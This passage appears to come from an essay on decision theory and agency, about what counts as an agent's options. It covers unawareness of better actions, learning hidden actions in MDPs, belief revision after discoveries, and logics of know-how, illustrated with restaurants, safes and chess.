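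Herrmann makes the related complaint that Jeffrey's theory takes the agent's options as given and doesn't represent how the agent works out what they are. Herrmann proposes looking for signs of control in the agent's own probabilities and desires. In the main example, the titan Hyperion wants to fight unless Artemis joins the battle, and he may find out whether she will. He is certain that he won't fight if he learns she is joining, and that he will if he learns nothing new. His probabilities follow his preferences, which indicates that he takes himself to control whether he fights. A weaker version covers agents who can only try to do something. For them, learning that an alternative is best must raise its probability, but not necessarily to 1.

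This test finds what an agent thinks she controls, which may differ from what she actually controls. It would also miss most of what the marksman controls. If he learned that the wind had picked up, he would adjust the rifle, but he wouldn't become certain that the barrel was at any particular angle.

### Options that describe nothing

Schwarz's own proposal starts from the robot's motor signals. Each signal has a label in the robot's system of probabilities, and the robot chooses among the labels. If it chooses the label X\*, it becomes certain of X\* and sends the corresponding signal X. The label has only probabilistic connections, not logical ones, to ordinary statements about the world, including "I move left" and even "I send a current down this wire". For example, the robot might assign a probability of 0.9 to moving left given X\*, and 0.1 to staying put. Schwarz calls the labels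 "virtual" option propositions, and suggests that all rational decisions, including human ones, work in roughly this way. In people, "control states" take the place of the motor signals, and can start a movement, shift attention or form a plan.

The usual formula for expected utility then applies to X\*. Unlike "eating a blueberry", X\* doesn't imply anything about which berry is on the shrub, so the risk of poisoning stays in the calculation. The probabilities in Jeffrey's gambles reappear as credences in outcomes given X\*. The agent can learn them, because choosing X\* and seeing herself move left gives her evidence about what X\* does, and over time she can find out when it fails.

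The evidence problem disappears, because the only thing an agent becomes certain of by choosing is a label. The cover problem disappears too, since there is a label for every control state, and the marksman can have 10,000 of them without being able to describe any. The ability problem is harder, because a hidden intervener could block a control state without the agent's knowledge, even though Schwarz stipulates that every label corresponds to one. The Ability condition therefore holds only because Schwarz excludes such cases from decision theory.

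In practice, little changes. When we advise someone on whether to eat a berry, we can usually still treat "eating a berry from this shrub" as an option, because it rarely matters which fingers she uses or whether there is a tiny chance that she is paralysed.

### Choosing B and getting C

The model also implies an answer to the puzzle about the agent who believes her options are A and B when they are actually A and C, although Schwarz doesn't explicitly return to it.

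Suppose a guest in a hot hotel room thinks that the left switch turns on a lamp and the right switch turns on a fan. The hotel has replaced the fan with an air conditioner, which she would like even better. The lamp is worth 2 to her and the fan 6, and she is 90% confident that the right switch will start the fan and 10% confident that it will do nothing. Pressing the right switch has an expected value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, against 2 for the left switch. So she ought to choose the option she associates with pressing the right switch, whatever she calls it, and the air conditioner will come on. We don't have to tell her to turn on the fan, which she can't do, or the air conditioner, which she doesn't know she can do.

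Suppose instead that both of those switches light the lamp, and a third switch, which she is sure is dead, controls the air conditioner. She still ought to press the right switch, which will light the lamp. Pressing the third switch would have the best result, and it is also one of her options, because the facts determine which options she has. But her beliefs determine how those options rank, and given her credences, pressing the third switch scores 0.

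### Lost in the woods with a flat phone

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz approaches the same issue through what people ought to do. Jones is lost in the woods with a map on his phone. A friend suggests that he should use it to find his way out, but the battery is flat. It would be absurd to insist that Jones ought to consult the map anyway, though he might be obliged, at most, to try.

Jones may not know about the battery, and another hiker could have exactly the same evidence and a working phone. As with Jane and Twin Jane, a subjective "ought" should require the same thing of both hikers, and if "ought" implies "can", it can't require either of them to consult the map.

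Schwarz finds a description that fits both situations by moving from the outcome towards the agent's inner acts. Suppose someone has replaced the safe drug in its package with the lethal one without Jill's knowledge. It is no longer true that she ought to give the safe drug, because she doesn't have it. Schwarz says that she ought to give the drug in that package, although it will kill her patient. But the package could be empty, or Jill could be about to have a seizure, in which case she ought only to try to open it. Every description of an outward act seems open to this kind of doubt. Schwarz ends with special inner acts, called "willings", whose availability is never in question.

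Ordinary speech doesn't go this far. Schwarz suggests that we usually ignore remote possibilities such as seizures, so we can truly say that a physician ought to examine her patient. But we can't ignore what is actually the case, so when the battery is flat, it is false that Jones ought to use his map.

Willings also have to be unusual in that we assess them as if they had entered the world from outside. We consider what a choice would lead to and ignore what would have led to it. Schwarz imagines Jack, who can get to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to hire it, because hiring it wouldn't make him rich.

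Together, these habits of thought give a picture in which agents have a set of inner acts, always know which of them are available, and perform them without anything in nature causing them to. Schwarz says the picture looks crazy and doubts it is true of any possible agent. But it is almost exactly how things would seem to a robot that chooses among labels. Such a robot has little need to doubt that a label is available, because a robot that is switched off isn't choosing anything. Its designers would also not want it to reason about what caused its choice, in case it picked a label just because that label would be a sign of a happier past. Schwarz suspects that people evolved to work in roughly this way, and concludes that the picture is a fiction we may have to keep using.

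The robot has to learn what it can do in the world, mostly by trial and error. If it has lifted several weights lighter and heavier than 18 kg, it can be confident of lifting 18 kg. It could always be wrong, as Jones is about his phone.

### How much of each view survives

Schwarz's proposal keeps the subjective view's ranking. Jones and the hiker with the working phone have the same evidence, so the same choice is right for both. As on the objective view, nobody gains an option by believing that she can fly. The marksman has his thousands of options even if he has never thought about them.

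The figure of 10,000 options depends on where the marksman's decision ends and the processes that carry it out begin. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz grants that a diner who decides to order pasta usually leaves the movements of her tongue and lips to lower-level systems. If such systems also control the marksman's joints, he might be choosing among only a few dozen options. Schwarz can reply that the marksman's adjustments respond to his goals and his information about the wind, but a diner's pronunciation can also respond to what she wants and knows.

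A long list of labels doesn't amount to much power either. A newly built robot could have all its labels without knowing what any of them does. A beginner with hands as steady as the marksman's has as many ways of aiming, and one of them would send the bullet into the centre of the target, so by Schwarz's definition she can hit it, just as Jill can cure her patient. But she would seldom choose the right way to aim, because she hasn't learned what each is likely to do.

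## A chooser who has never thought of the best action

The beginner with the rifle has thought of hitting the target, but sometimes people miss the best thing they could do because it has never occurred to them. Suppose Leila is deciding which of the town's 40 restaurants to take her partner to for dinner. She has heard of 15 of them, and 5 come to mind this evening. She and her partner would most enjoy a Georgian restaurant that opened last month two streets away. It has a free table, but she has never heard of it.

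Going to the restaurant is an objective option for Leila in Schwarz's sense, because she would get there if she believed it existed and decided to go. It isn't a subjective option, because she can't consider a restaurant she doesn't know about.

### Doubt and unawareness

Jane doubted that she could ford the creek, but she did consider it. Leila similarly doubts that she can get a table at an Italian restaurant, which may be full, so she prefers a bistro that is sure to have one and is worth 6 to her.

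The Georgian restaurant would be worth 10, but it isn't in her ranking because she has never thought of it. She has no doubts or other credences about it that she could correct, and she made no mistake in comparing the restaurants she did think of.

Steele and Stefánsson count a person as unaware of anything she couldn't factor into her decision at the time, even if a little more reflection would bring it to mind. This covers people who lack the concepts to entertain a possibility and people who are merely absent-minded. So this evening Leila is unaware of the Georgian restaurant and of the ten restaurants she has heard of but doesn't think of. Steele and Stefánsson accept this because they are interested in what enters into a decision, and a forgotten restaurant has no more influence on Leila's choice than an unknown one.

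In their main example, a conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She thinks she has two options, which are to release a moth that may eat the cactus or to go on uprooting it by hand. She isn't sure the moth will eat it, and a credence of, say, 0.9 can represent that doubt. But she has not considered that the moth might eat native plants instead, or that a chemical might kill the cactus at less risk. She is therefore unaware both of a possible consequence and of a possible option. (In Australia in the 1920s, the moth did eradicate the cactus.)

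A person can be unaware of an act whether or not it is open to them. Steele and Stefánsson assume that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the decision-makers were unaware that wind and sunlight could supply power on a large scale. No decision they could have made that year would have produced a working solar farm, so they didn't have that option. Leila does have the option she hasn't thought of.

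People can also know that they are probably unaware of something. Leila can predict that looking at a map would show her restaurants she doesn't know about, even though she can't predict which ones. Suppose the time and trouble of looking lower her score by 0.5, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of finding somewhere worth 9. Looking scores 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 6 − 0.5 = 6.4, which is more than the 6 for going straight to the bistro. If she were certain that she already knew every restaurant worth visiting, looking would score only 5.5. Under a rule based on her own beliefs, searching for options she can't name can therefore be the best choice, but only if she suspects that there are some.

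### Filtered options and imagined options

In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out that most decision experiments start from a given set of options, although in everyday life usually nobody asks you to choose between A, B and C. There are two ways to explain where Leila's five restaurants come from.

One approach is to start with all 40 restaurants open to her and remove those she doesn't consider. She doesn't know about 25 of them, and she forgets or overlooks another 10. The options are still places she could go, and her mind only determines which of them she chooses among.

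The philosopher Polaris Koi rejects this account in *Options as mentalia*, a talk on the programme of the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. Koi holds that options are themselves mental representations. A representation of a course of behaviour is an option for an agent if it can guide her action and she takes the behaviour to be feasible for her.

One of Koi's arguments is that people choose from finite sets. The world affords infinitely many things to do, but a mind can generate only finitely many representations, so if options are representations, there can only be finitely many of them. This doesn't rule out filtering, since a filter can also leave five restaurants, however many it starts with. But Koi's account has the advantage of explaining the limit, while a defender of filtering has to explain separately why so few options get through.

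Koi's other argument is about creative choice. A painter deliberating about what to paint is envisioning something new, not selecting from things she has found in the world. A defender of filtering could reply that any picture she might imagine was open to her before she thought of it, because some series of brushstrokes would produce it. That is true in the same sense that the marksman has thousands of ways of aiming. But the filter would then have to start with every possible series of brushstrokes and remove nearly all of them, which is a strange description of how someone comes to think of a picture.

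Koi adds that options can come from mistaken beliefs, which is another problem for the filter. John was deliberating about whether to leave the room, unaware that his door was locked. Leaving was not open to him, so it can't be one of the open actions that remained after his mind had removed others. But the marksman is a problem for Koi, because he seems to choose among far more ways of aiming than he has thoughts about.

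### The would-be doctor

Koi uses the account to distinguish two ways in which a disadvantaged background can narrow someone's choices. One person never considers becoming a doctor because she lacks the information she would need to imagine it. Another can imagine it, but judges that it isn't feasible for her because of how she sees herself and her capabilities. On Koi's view, neither has the option. By Steele and Stefánsson's definition, only the first is unaware of becoming a doctor as an option.

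The distinction is useful, since a careers talk might help the first person and do nothing for the second. But we can't learn from Koi's account alone what the second person is missing. Two school-leavers might have the same thoughts about medicine and both dismiss it as impossible for someone like them. One has excellent grades, and the nearest medical school would give her a place and a scholarship. The other has failed chemistry, and no medical school would admit her. If options are mental representations, the two have the same options. Yet only the first is passing up a career open to her, and we can discover this only by looking at grades, admission rules and fees.

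Koi could reply that the account is descriptive and is meant to identify what people actually choose from. This reply seems fair, and the account is suited to predicting that neither school-leaver will apply. But a judgement of feasibility can be right or wrong, and to tell which, we also need a list of what each of them could actually do. We would need that list to measure how much agency they have, too.

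It is also unclear how confident a person has to be before she takes something to be feasible. Suppose the first school-leaver thinks she has a 10% chance of getting in, becoming a doctor is worth 100 to her, and applying makes her 5 worse off. The expected value of applying is then 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, against 0 for not applying, so she should apply even though she expects a rejection. If she discards every plan she expects to fail before weighing her options, she will never do this calculation.

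### A decision process with hidden actions

The computer scientists Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, keep both lists in one model. An ordinary Markov decision process has a single list of actions for each state. Theirs has the full list and a shorter list of the actions that the agent is aware of at the outset. The agent can perform an action only once it is aware of it. (Leaning on a button by accident doesn't count, though Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, note that this can happen.)

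The agent also has an action called "explore" in every state. Exploring doesn't change the state, but may make the agent aware of a new action. The probability that it does is D(j, t), the discovery probability, where j is the number of actions still hidden in that state and t − 1 is the number of times the agent has already explored there without success. For Leila, exploring would be looking at the map. An agent that doesn't suspect it is missing anything has no reason to explore. Halpern and colleagues don't consider such agents, since their hidden actions can't affect their decisions.

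How D changes with t depends on the search. If you are looking for the power button on a new phone, your chances improve with every spot you rule out, because the surface is small and the button must be somewhere. If you are looking for a proof of a conjecture, each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists, so D falls. If you test possible actions at random, D stays the same.

The model's intended applications include robots. A humanoid robot may have more than 20 degrees of freedom, and engineers can program a few basic routines by hand, such as walking on a level floor, but not every routine it might need on uneven rocks. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) gives the example of an autonomous helicopter that can perform a huge number of actions, most of which would make it crash. The model's list of hidden actions therefore includes only the useful ones, so the many ways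 to crash don't count toward the helicopter's agency.

### When exploration is enough

Halpern and colleagues ask when an agent can learn to play near-optimally. For any margin of error and any risk of failure above zero, such an agent can eventually earn an average reward within that margin of the best possible for an agent that knows every action, with no more than that risk of failing.

The answer depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities for a single hidden action:

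D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + ...

If this sum is infinite, the agent can learn to play near-optimally. If it is finite and no single exploration is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee near-optimal play, provided that a hidden action might be better than anything the agent already knows how to do. (If the process has only one state, this second result uses D(j, t) for the actual number of hidden actions, j.)

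To see why, suppose one action is hidden. The agent still hasn't found it after T explorations only if every one of them failed, so:

P(missed after T) = (1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × ... × (1 − D(1, T))

Now suppose the chance of finding the action on the t-th exploration is 1/(t + 1). The chance of missing it is then

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. After 9 explorations the chance of having missed the action is 10%, after 99 it is 1%, and it falls towards 0 as the agent goes on. The agent finds the action with probability 1. This agrees with the condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit.

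If the chance on the t-th exploration is instead 1/(t + 1)², the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product is

P(missed after T) = (T + 2) / (2(T + 1))

The probability that the agent has not yet found the action is 0.55 after 9 explorations and 0.505 after 99, and it approaches 1/2 without falling below it. The agent therefore has a 50% chance of never finding the action. The condition gives the same result, because 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... adds up to only about 0.645.

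The sum matters because it bounds the product. Since 1 − x is never more than e to the power −x, the chance of missing the action is at most e to the power of minus the sum, so it is 0 when the sum is infinite. In the second case, this upper limit is about 0.52 and the true value is 0.5. Halpern and colleagues also prove a lower limit, which is about 0.48 for these figures.

The second case is the paper's own example, in which the agent's unawareness is very limited. The agent knows that exactly one action is hidden and how much reward that action would bring. If the known action gives a reward of 6 per step and the hidden one gives 10, the agent's expected reward can't exceed 8 per step, halfway between the two. A mathematician can similarly know what a proof would be worth without knowing how to construct it.

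An earlier and longer version of the paper, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), describes an unusual case in which knowing the number of hidden actions does help. In this case, each search becomes harder the more actions there are to find, with D(j, t) = 1/(t + j). An agent that knows there are at most 10 hidden actions must explore a state 190 times without success to reduce the chance that it has missed something there to 5%. An agent with no upper limit on the number can never conclude from its failures that little is left to find, because there might be so many hidden actions that failure was to be expected. The best of them might yield ten times its current reward.

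### How long it takes

An agent that will eventually discover an action may still take impractically long to do so. Halpern and colleagues count learning as quick if the time it takes is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the time the best policy needs to reach its usual average reward, and the inverses of the permitted error and risk. Their condition is that the sum of the first T discovery probabilities grows at least as fast as a multiple of the logarithm of T. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of T, the agent can still learn, but it needs exponential time.

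The table compares four rates of discovering one hidden action. The third is an invented rate for which the chance of not having found the action after T explorations is exactly ln 2 / ln(T + 2).

| Chance of success on the t-th exploration | Sum of the chances | Chance of missing the action for ever | Explorations needed to cut the chance of missing it to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | infinite | 0 | 44 |
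| 1/(t + 1) | infinite | 0 | 99 |
| 1 − ln(t + 1)/ln(t + 2) | infinite | 0 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | about 0.645 | 1/2 | no number is enough |

The third agent does better than the fourth. After 99 explorations, its chance of having missed the action is about 15%, compared with 50.5% for the fourth. But it can't reduce that chance to 1% in any practical amount of time. Even polynomial time can be very long. Suppose a robot tests random sequences of movements, and one in a trillion is useful. Its discovery probability is constant, so it counts as a quick learner, but it needs about 4.6 trillion tests to reduce its chance of failure to 1%.

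These figures also illustrate effective ability for an agent with hidden actions. If the chance of success on the t-th exploration is 1/(t + 1) and the agent has time for nine explorations before it must act, it has a 90% chance of finding the hidden action. An agent with the same full list of actions and the same starting list has no chance of finding it if it wouldn't explore at all.

Halpern and colleagues also give a learning method, URMAX, which works whenever near-optimal play is possible. It builds on an earlier method, RMAX, in which the agent assumes that anything it hasn't yet tried often enough brings the highest possible reward, which gives it a reason to try it. URMAX makes the same assumption about exploring, but only for a set number of attempts in each state. After that, the agent assumes there is nothing left to find in that state.

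The method sets this limit using the discovery probabilities, which Halpern and colleagues describe as the agent's subjective probabilities. The guarantee therefore depends on the agent being right about how hard it is to find something new. Suppose there is one state and the permitted risk is 5%. If the agent thinks each exploration has a 10% chance of success, it will stop after 44 explorations. If the true chance is 1%, it has a 64% chance of stopping too soon.

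### Learning from someone who knows

Leila might do better to ask a friend than to study a map. Innes and Lascarides replace random discovery with advice from an expert who knows the whole decision process, wants to help and is never wrong. The expert mostly lets the learner make its own mistakes. It steps in only if it hasn't given advice for some time, a better action was available, and the learner is either doing worse than the expert will tolerate or has failed to finish the task in a reasonable time. It then names the better action, which the learner may never have heard of.

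The learner can also discover that it is unaware of some feature of its situation. Suppose the expert recommends taking an umbrella on one occasion and leaving it behind on another, and the two occasions look identical to the learner. Since the expert is never wrong, there must be a difference the learner can't see. The learner asks what the difference was and learns about rain.

Innes and Lascarides prove that if every feature of the situation matters to the best policy, the learner's long-run shortfall from that policy is no greater than the expert tolerates, whatever the learner was aware of at the start. They also tested the method on two standard problems. In the smaller one, a robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. It has four possible actions, but at first it is aware only of moving. It soon learned of the actions it needed and settled on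 the best policy. The larger problem was a factory with 14 actions and about 774,000 combinations of state and action. The learner was at first aware of only four actions, and it also reached the best policy.

With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot typically never found out that it could get an umbrella, because the expert didn't think such a minor improvement worth mentioning. Not knowing made little difference to the robot's total reward. A list of the actions an agent is unaware of is therefore a poor guide to how much reward it loses, since a missing action may determine whether the agent succeeds or may, like the umbrella, matter only a little.

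### Beliefs after a discovery

Once Leila has heard of the Georgian restaurant, she has to fit it into what she already believes. In standard Bayesian learning, new evidence rules out possibilities, and the agent divides their probability among those that remain. Discovering a new option adds possibilities instead. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), presents a theory of how beliefs should change in such cases.

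They define a state of the world as a full specification of what each act would lead to. If Leila knows only the bistro and the Italian restaurant, and dinner at each could be good or bad, there are four states. Say she gives them these probabilities:

- both good: 0.4
- only the bistro good: 0.3
- only the Italian good: 0.2
- neither good: 0.1

When she hears of the Georgian restaurant, each state splits in two, according to whether dinner there would be good or bad, so there are now eight. Karni and Vierø prove that, if her preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, the ratios between the old states' probabilities carry over to the pairs that replace them. Since the four pairs cover every possibility, their probabilities must still be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so her beliefs about the old restaurants stay the same.

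A chooser can also discover a new consequence. Columbus could consider reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding a continent he had never heard of. Such a discovery adds states instead of splitting the old ones, so the old probabilities shrink in proportion to make room. If Leila discovered a new way for a dinner to turn out and gave the new states a total probability of 0.1, the probabilities of her original four states would fall to 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09.

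But the theory doesn't determine how likely the new possibilities are. Leila could split the 0.4 into 0.36 for a good Georgian dinner and 0.04 for a bad one, or the other way round, and the ratios between the pairs would be the same, so she can't use the theory to decide whether to go there. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same limitation, since it covers how to revise initial probabilities but not how to set them. That is true, but it does little to help someone who has just discovered an option and has to decide whether to take it.

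Keeping the old ratios seems to help in practice. When Innes and Lascarides's learner discovers a new feature of its situation, it starts from its earlier conclusions about what depends on what and gives a small share of their probability to hypotheses that involve the new feature. In both test problems, it learned faster than a version that discarded its earlier conclusions after each discovery.

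A discovery can also show that some earlier beliefs were wrong. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that rule out states the agent previously thought possible. In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) found no systematic departure from the theory in people's responses when the new situation kept elements of the old one. But when the old rules might have stopped applying altogether, people eventually replaced their picture of the world with a completely different one. The school-leaver with excellent grades may have to do the same if she learns that medical schools do admit people like her. She would gain an option and also find out that her way of judging what is feasible was wrong, and she may have used it to dismiss other careers too.

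## A safe whose combination is unknown

Nadia is standing in front of a safe with a six-digit combination. Unlike Leila, who had never heard of the restaurant she would have liked best, Nadia can list all her options, which are the million settings from 000000 to 999999. She can turn the dials to any of them and knows that exactly one opens the safe, but she doesn't know which.

The combination is 402917. Nadia could decide to dial that number, so opening the safe is an objective option for her. But if she has only one attempt, her chance of success is one in a million. Jill was in the same position with her two packages.

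### Knowing that there is a way, and knowing a way

Nadia knows that some setting opens the safe. She doesn't know of any setting that it opens the safe. The two claims differ only in their order:

- In every situation she can't rule out, there is a setting that opens the safe.
- There is a setting that opens the safe in every situation she can't rule out.

The upper claim is true because the setting may vary from one situation to the next. The lower claim is false because it requires a single setting that works in every situation, and none does. Philosophers call the upper kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the lower kind *de re*. Logicians who write about know-how usually mean the *de re* kind.

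*The Priority of the Epistemic* uses the term "epistemic burden" for all the facts and skills a person would still have to learn to reach a goal deliberately and not by luck. Nadia's burden is small because she needs to learn only one number, which she could work out from the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions.

### From "can" to knowing what to do

The safe example comes from an early paper on artificial intelligence, *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that could work out what it can do. They modelled the world as a system of interacting machines. To find out whether one machine can bring about a result, they disconnected it from the others and asked whether any sequence of signals sent in its place would produce that result.

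For a person, the answer depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at the joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut where the nerves reach the muscles, he can't, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never tried. McCarthy and Hayes also imagine an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, which holds his knowledge. If we cut there, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it, although he could dial the same digits if someone read them out. McCarthy and Hayes think each of these senses of "can" is useful and we shouldn't look for a single best one.

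They then turn to safes. A rule for an ordinary lock can state that whoever has the right key can open it, but it isn't clear what it would mean to "have" a combination such as 34125. So they introduce a term for a person's *idea* of the combination. Anyone can dial her own idea of the combination, so if it matches the real one, she can open the safe.

Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, objects that this requirement is too weak. Suppose the combination is 11L-22R-33L. Anyone who can work a dial can dial 11L-22R-33L, and doing so opens the safe, so it seems to follow that she can open it even if she doesn't know the combination.

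A planning program of the time could have handled this by listing "knows the combination" among the conditions for dialling, but it would then have needed separate conditions for telephone numbers, passwords, and so on. Moore covers all these cases with one principle, that the agent must know what action to take. If someone tells Nadia to "dial the combination of the safe", she understands the words and knows that obeying them would open the safe, but she doesn't know which digits to dial. She can carry out the instruction "Dial 402917", which is what philosophers call a rigid designator, a description that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. "The combination of the safe" is not rigid, because it picks out different numbers in different situations.

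On Moore's account, an agent can achieve a goal by a simple action if she meets two conditions:

1. She knows which action it is.
2. She knows that performing it will achieve the goal.

Everyday actions have the same knowledge preconditions, though we seldom notice them. A robot that can move any block may still be unable to follow the instruction to move "my favourite block" back to its original position, because it doesn't know which block is meant or where it was.

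For a plan with several steps, Moore requires less knowledge at the start. Suppose Nadia knows the combination is on a paper in her pocket. She knows how to read the paper, and she knows that once she has read it she will know what to dial. By Moore's definition, she can therefore open the safe, even though she doesn't yet know the combination.

### Two states and four strategies

A smaller safe makes the formal treatment easier to follow. Suppose it has two buttons, A and B, and only one press is allowed. In state 1 button A opens the safe, and in state 2 button B does. The actual state is 1, but Nadia can't tell the two apart. A strategy assigns a button to each state, so there are four:

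| Strategy | Press in state 1 | Press in state 2 | Opens the safe in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | state 1 only |
| Always B | B | B | state 2 only |
| Matching | A | B | both states |
| Mismatching | B | A | neither state |

The matching strategy never fails, so a winning strategy exists. But Nadia can't follow it, because she would have to press different buttons in states that look the same to her. *Uniform Strategies* (2012) describes such strategies as not "playable". A uniform strategy prescribes the same act in situations the agent can't tell apart. Only "always A" and "always B" are uniform, and neither works in both states.

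Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, describe a traveller at a fork where a sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. The traveller has a strategy for reaching prosperity and knows she has one, but she doesn't know how to use it. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) finds that several logics define know-how in the same way: an agent knows how to bring something about if a single strategy brings it about in every state she can't distinguish from the actual one.

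A strategy can be uniform and successful without giving the agent know-how. "Always A" is uniform, and since the actual state is 1, it would open the safe. *Representing Strategies* (2016) points out that performing a uniform strategy that ensures a result doesn't entail knowing that it does. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) distinguishes three readings of the claim that an agent can achieve a goal. For Nadia they come out as follows:

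| Reading | What it requires | Nadia in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Merely uniform | some uniform strategy works | true, "always A" does |
| *De dicto* | she knows that some strategy works | true, there is one in each state |
| *De re* | she knows of some strategy that it works | false |

If Nadia also couldn't rule out that the lock is broken, the *de dicto* reading would be false too. The merely uniform reading would still be true, because it depends only on the actual state and the strategies she can follow.

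### What she ought to do when she doesn't know how

Suppose a child is trapped in the safe. Nadia knows that she objectively ought to open it, but this doesn't help her choose a number. The philosopher John Horty studies such cases in stit logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that". *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) sets out three of his puzzles.

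In each puzzle someone puts a coin on a table and hides it. The agent can bet that it is heads up, bet that it is tails up, or refrain. A correct bet wins €10 and an incorrect one wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in whether refraining pays €5, €10 or nothing.

In Horty's original logic, an agent ought to do whatever all her best acts have in common, and the best acts depend on how the coin actually lies. If we simply add knowledge to this logic, each puzzle has an odd result:

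- If refraining pays €5, the best act is to bet heads when the coin is heads up and tails when it is tails up. Both are bets, so the agent knows that she ought to bet, although she may lose a certain €5 by doing so.
- If refraining pays €10, it ties with the winning bet. It is then false that she ought to refrain, although refraining is the only way to be sure of €10.
- If refraining pays nothing, only the winning bet is best, so she knows that she ought to win. But there is no act by which she can knowingly win.

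Nadia is in the same position as in the last of these. She knows what she ought to achieve but can't knowingly achieve it, which conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

Horty's solution uses action types. Betting heads is the same type of action whichever way the coin lies, though it wins in one case and loses in the other. What the agent ought to do depends on how each type turns out in all the situations she can't tell apart. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that in Horty's models an agent can't know which action she is performing. They keep the original ought as the objective one and add a subjective ought, which compares each act together with its counterparts in the situations the agent can't tell apart.

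Comparing the acts state by state gives more plausible answers to the puzzles. When refraining pays €10, it is never worse than a bet and sometimes better, so the agent ought to refrain. When it pays €5, neither betting nor refraining is at least as good as the other in both states, so both are permissible. When it pays nothing, she ought to bet, but it is no longer true that she ought to win. Similarly, Nadia ought to try some number, but there is no particular number she ought to try.

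These state-by-state comparisons leave out the agent's credences. If she is 90% sure that the coin is heads up, betting heads has an expected value of €9, but the comparisons still permit her to take €5 for refraining. The expected utility rule uses her credences and ranks betting heads above refraining, provided the options are acts like "bet heads" and not "win".

### A chess player's missing strategy

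Nadia lacks information about the safe, but a chess player can see the whole board and still not know how to win. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, imagines that Boris, an average player, is in a position from which he could force a win against Bobby, a grandmaster. Bobby knows the winning strategy, but Boris doesn't.

Werner therefore gives each agent two sets of strategies. The objective strategies, Π, are all those logically possible in the game. The subjective strategies, Δ, are those the agent can generate from the pieces of strategy he has learned. An agent can objectively achieve a goal if some strategy in Π leads to it whatever the other agents do, and can subjectively achieve it if some strategy in Δ does. Boris's winning strategy is in Π but not in Δ.

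"Subjective" here doesn't mean that Boris believes he can win, so a false belief that he can would add nothing to Δ. Werner concedes that the definition merges being able to produce a plan with realising that one can. A player who would find the winning move as soon as he looked for it might still resign because he thinks his position is hopeless. Without the requirement that the agent realise what he can do, Δ is close to effective ability.

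New information can let an agent do more in either case. Werner notes that learning more about the state of the world reduces the number of possibilities but increases the number of strategies an agent can follow. If someone will tell Nadia which state the two-button safe is in before she presses anything, she can follow all four strategies instead of two. Boris needs someone like Bobby to show him the strategy, but he doesn't need to learn anything about the position.

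### How long she has

So far Nadia has had only one attempt. If she can keep trying, and each attempt takes ten seconds, she can go through all million combinations in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days:

| Time allowed | Combinations tried | Chance that the safe is open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 hour | 360 | 0.036% |
| 1 day | 8,640 | 0.86% |
| 30 days | 259,200 | 26% |
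| 116 days | all | 100% |

Dialling every number in turn is a uniform strategy, because Nadia would dial the same sequence whatever the combination was. It also works in every situation she can't rule out. So she does know how to open the safe, provided she can dial continuously for 116 days.

Whether Nadia knows how to open the safe under a given logic therefore depends on how that logic defines a strategy. Wang and de Haan (2026), in *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is $\Delta^p_2$-Complete*, describe two traditions. One requires a single joint action that ensures the goal, and Nadia has none. The other allows a plan with many steps, provided that she can carry it out, that it always ends, and that it guarantees the goal. *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) uses a version of the second in which a plan is any finite sequence of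 basic actions. By that standard, Nadia would also know how to open a safe with a 50-digit combination, although trying every number would take about 3 × 10⁴³ years.

The search also depends on her memory. If Nadia forgot each attempt, every attempt would look the same to her, and a uniform strategy would have her dial the same number forever. She could do better by choosing at random each time, but she would repeat some numbers. After a million attempts, her chance of having opened the safe would be only 63%.

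### Printing the factors of a huge number

Time matters even more when the obstacle is computation. Suppose a program can print any string of digits and must print the two prime factors of a certain 600-digit number, each about 300 digits long. Printing the right answer would take less than a second. In the bare objective sense, the program can print the factors of this number or any other. But if its only method is to test possible divisors one by one, it would need more than 10²⁷⁰ years to find them, even at a billion billion tests per second.

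Uniform strategies don't solve this problem. A number has the same factors in every possible situation, so "print this string", with the right digits filled in, is a uniform strategy that always works. The definition correctly implied that Nadia doesn't know how to open the safe, but it also implies that the program knows how to factor the number, because it assumes that agents know everything that follows from what they know. The factors follow from the number itself, whereas Nadia can't deduce the combination from anything she knows. For the same reason, Boris would count as knowing how to win.

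McCarthy and Hayes had already listed three senses in which a program might be able to achieve a goal:

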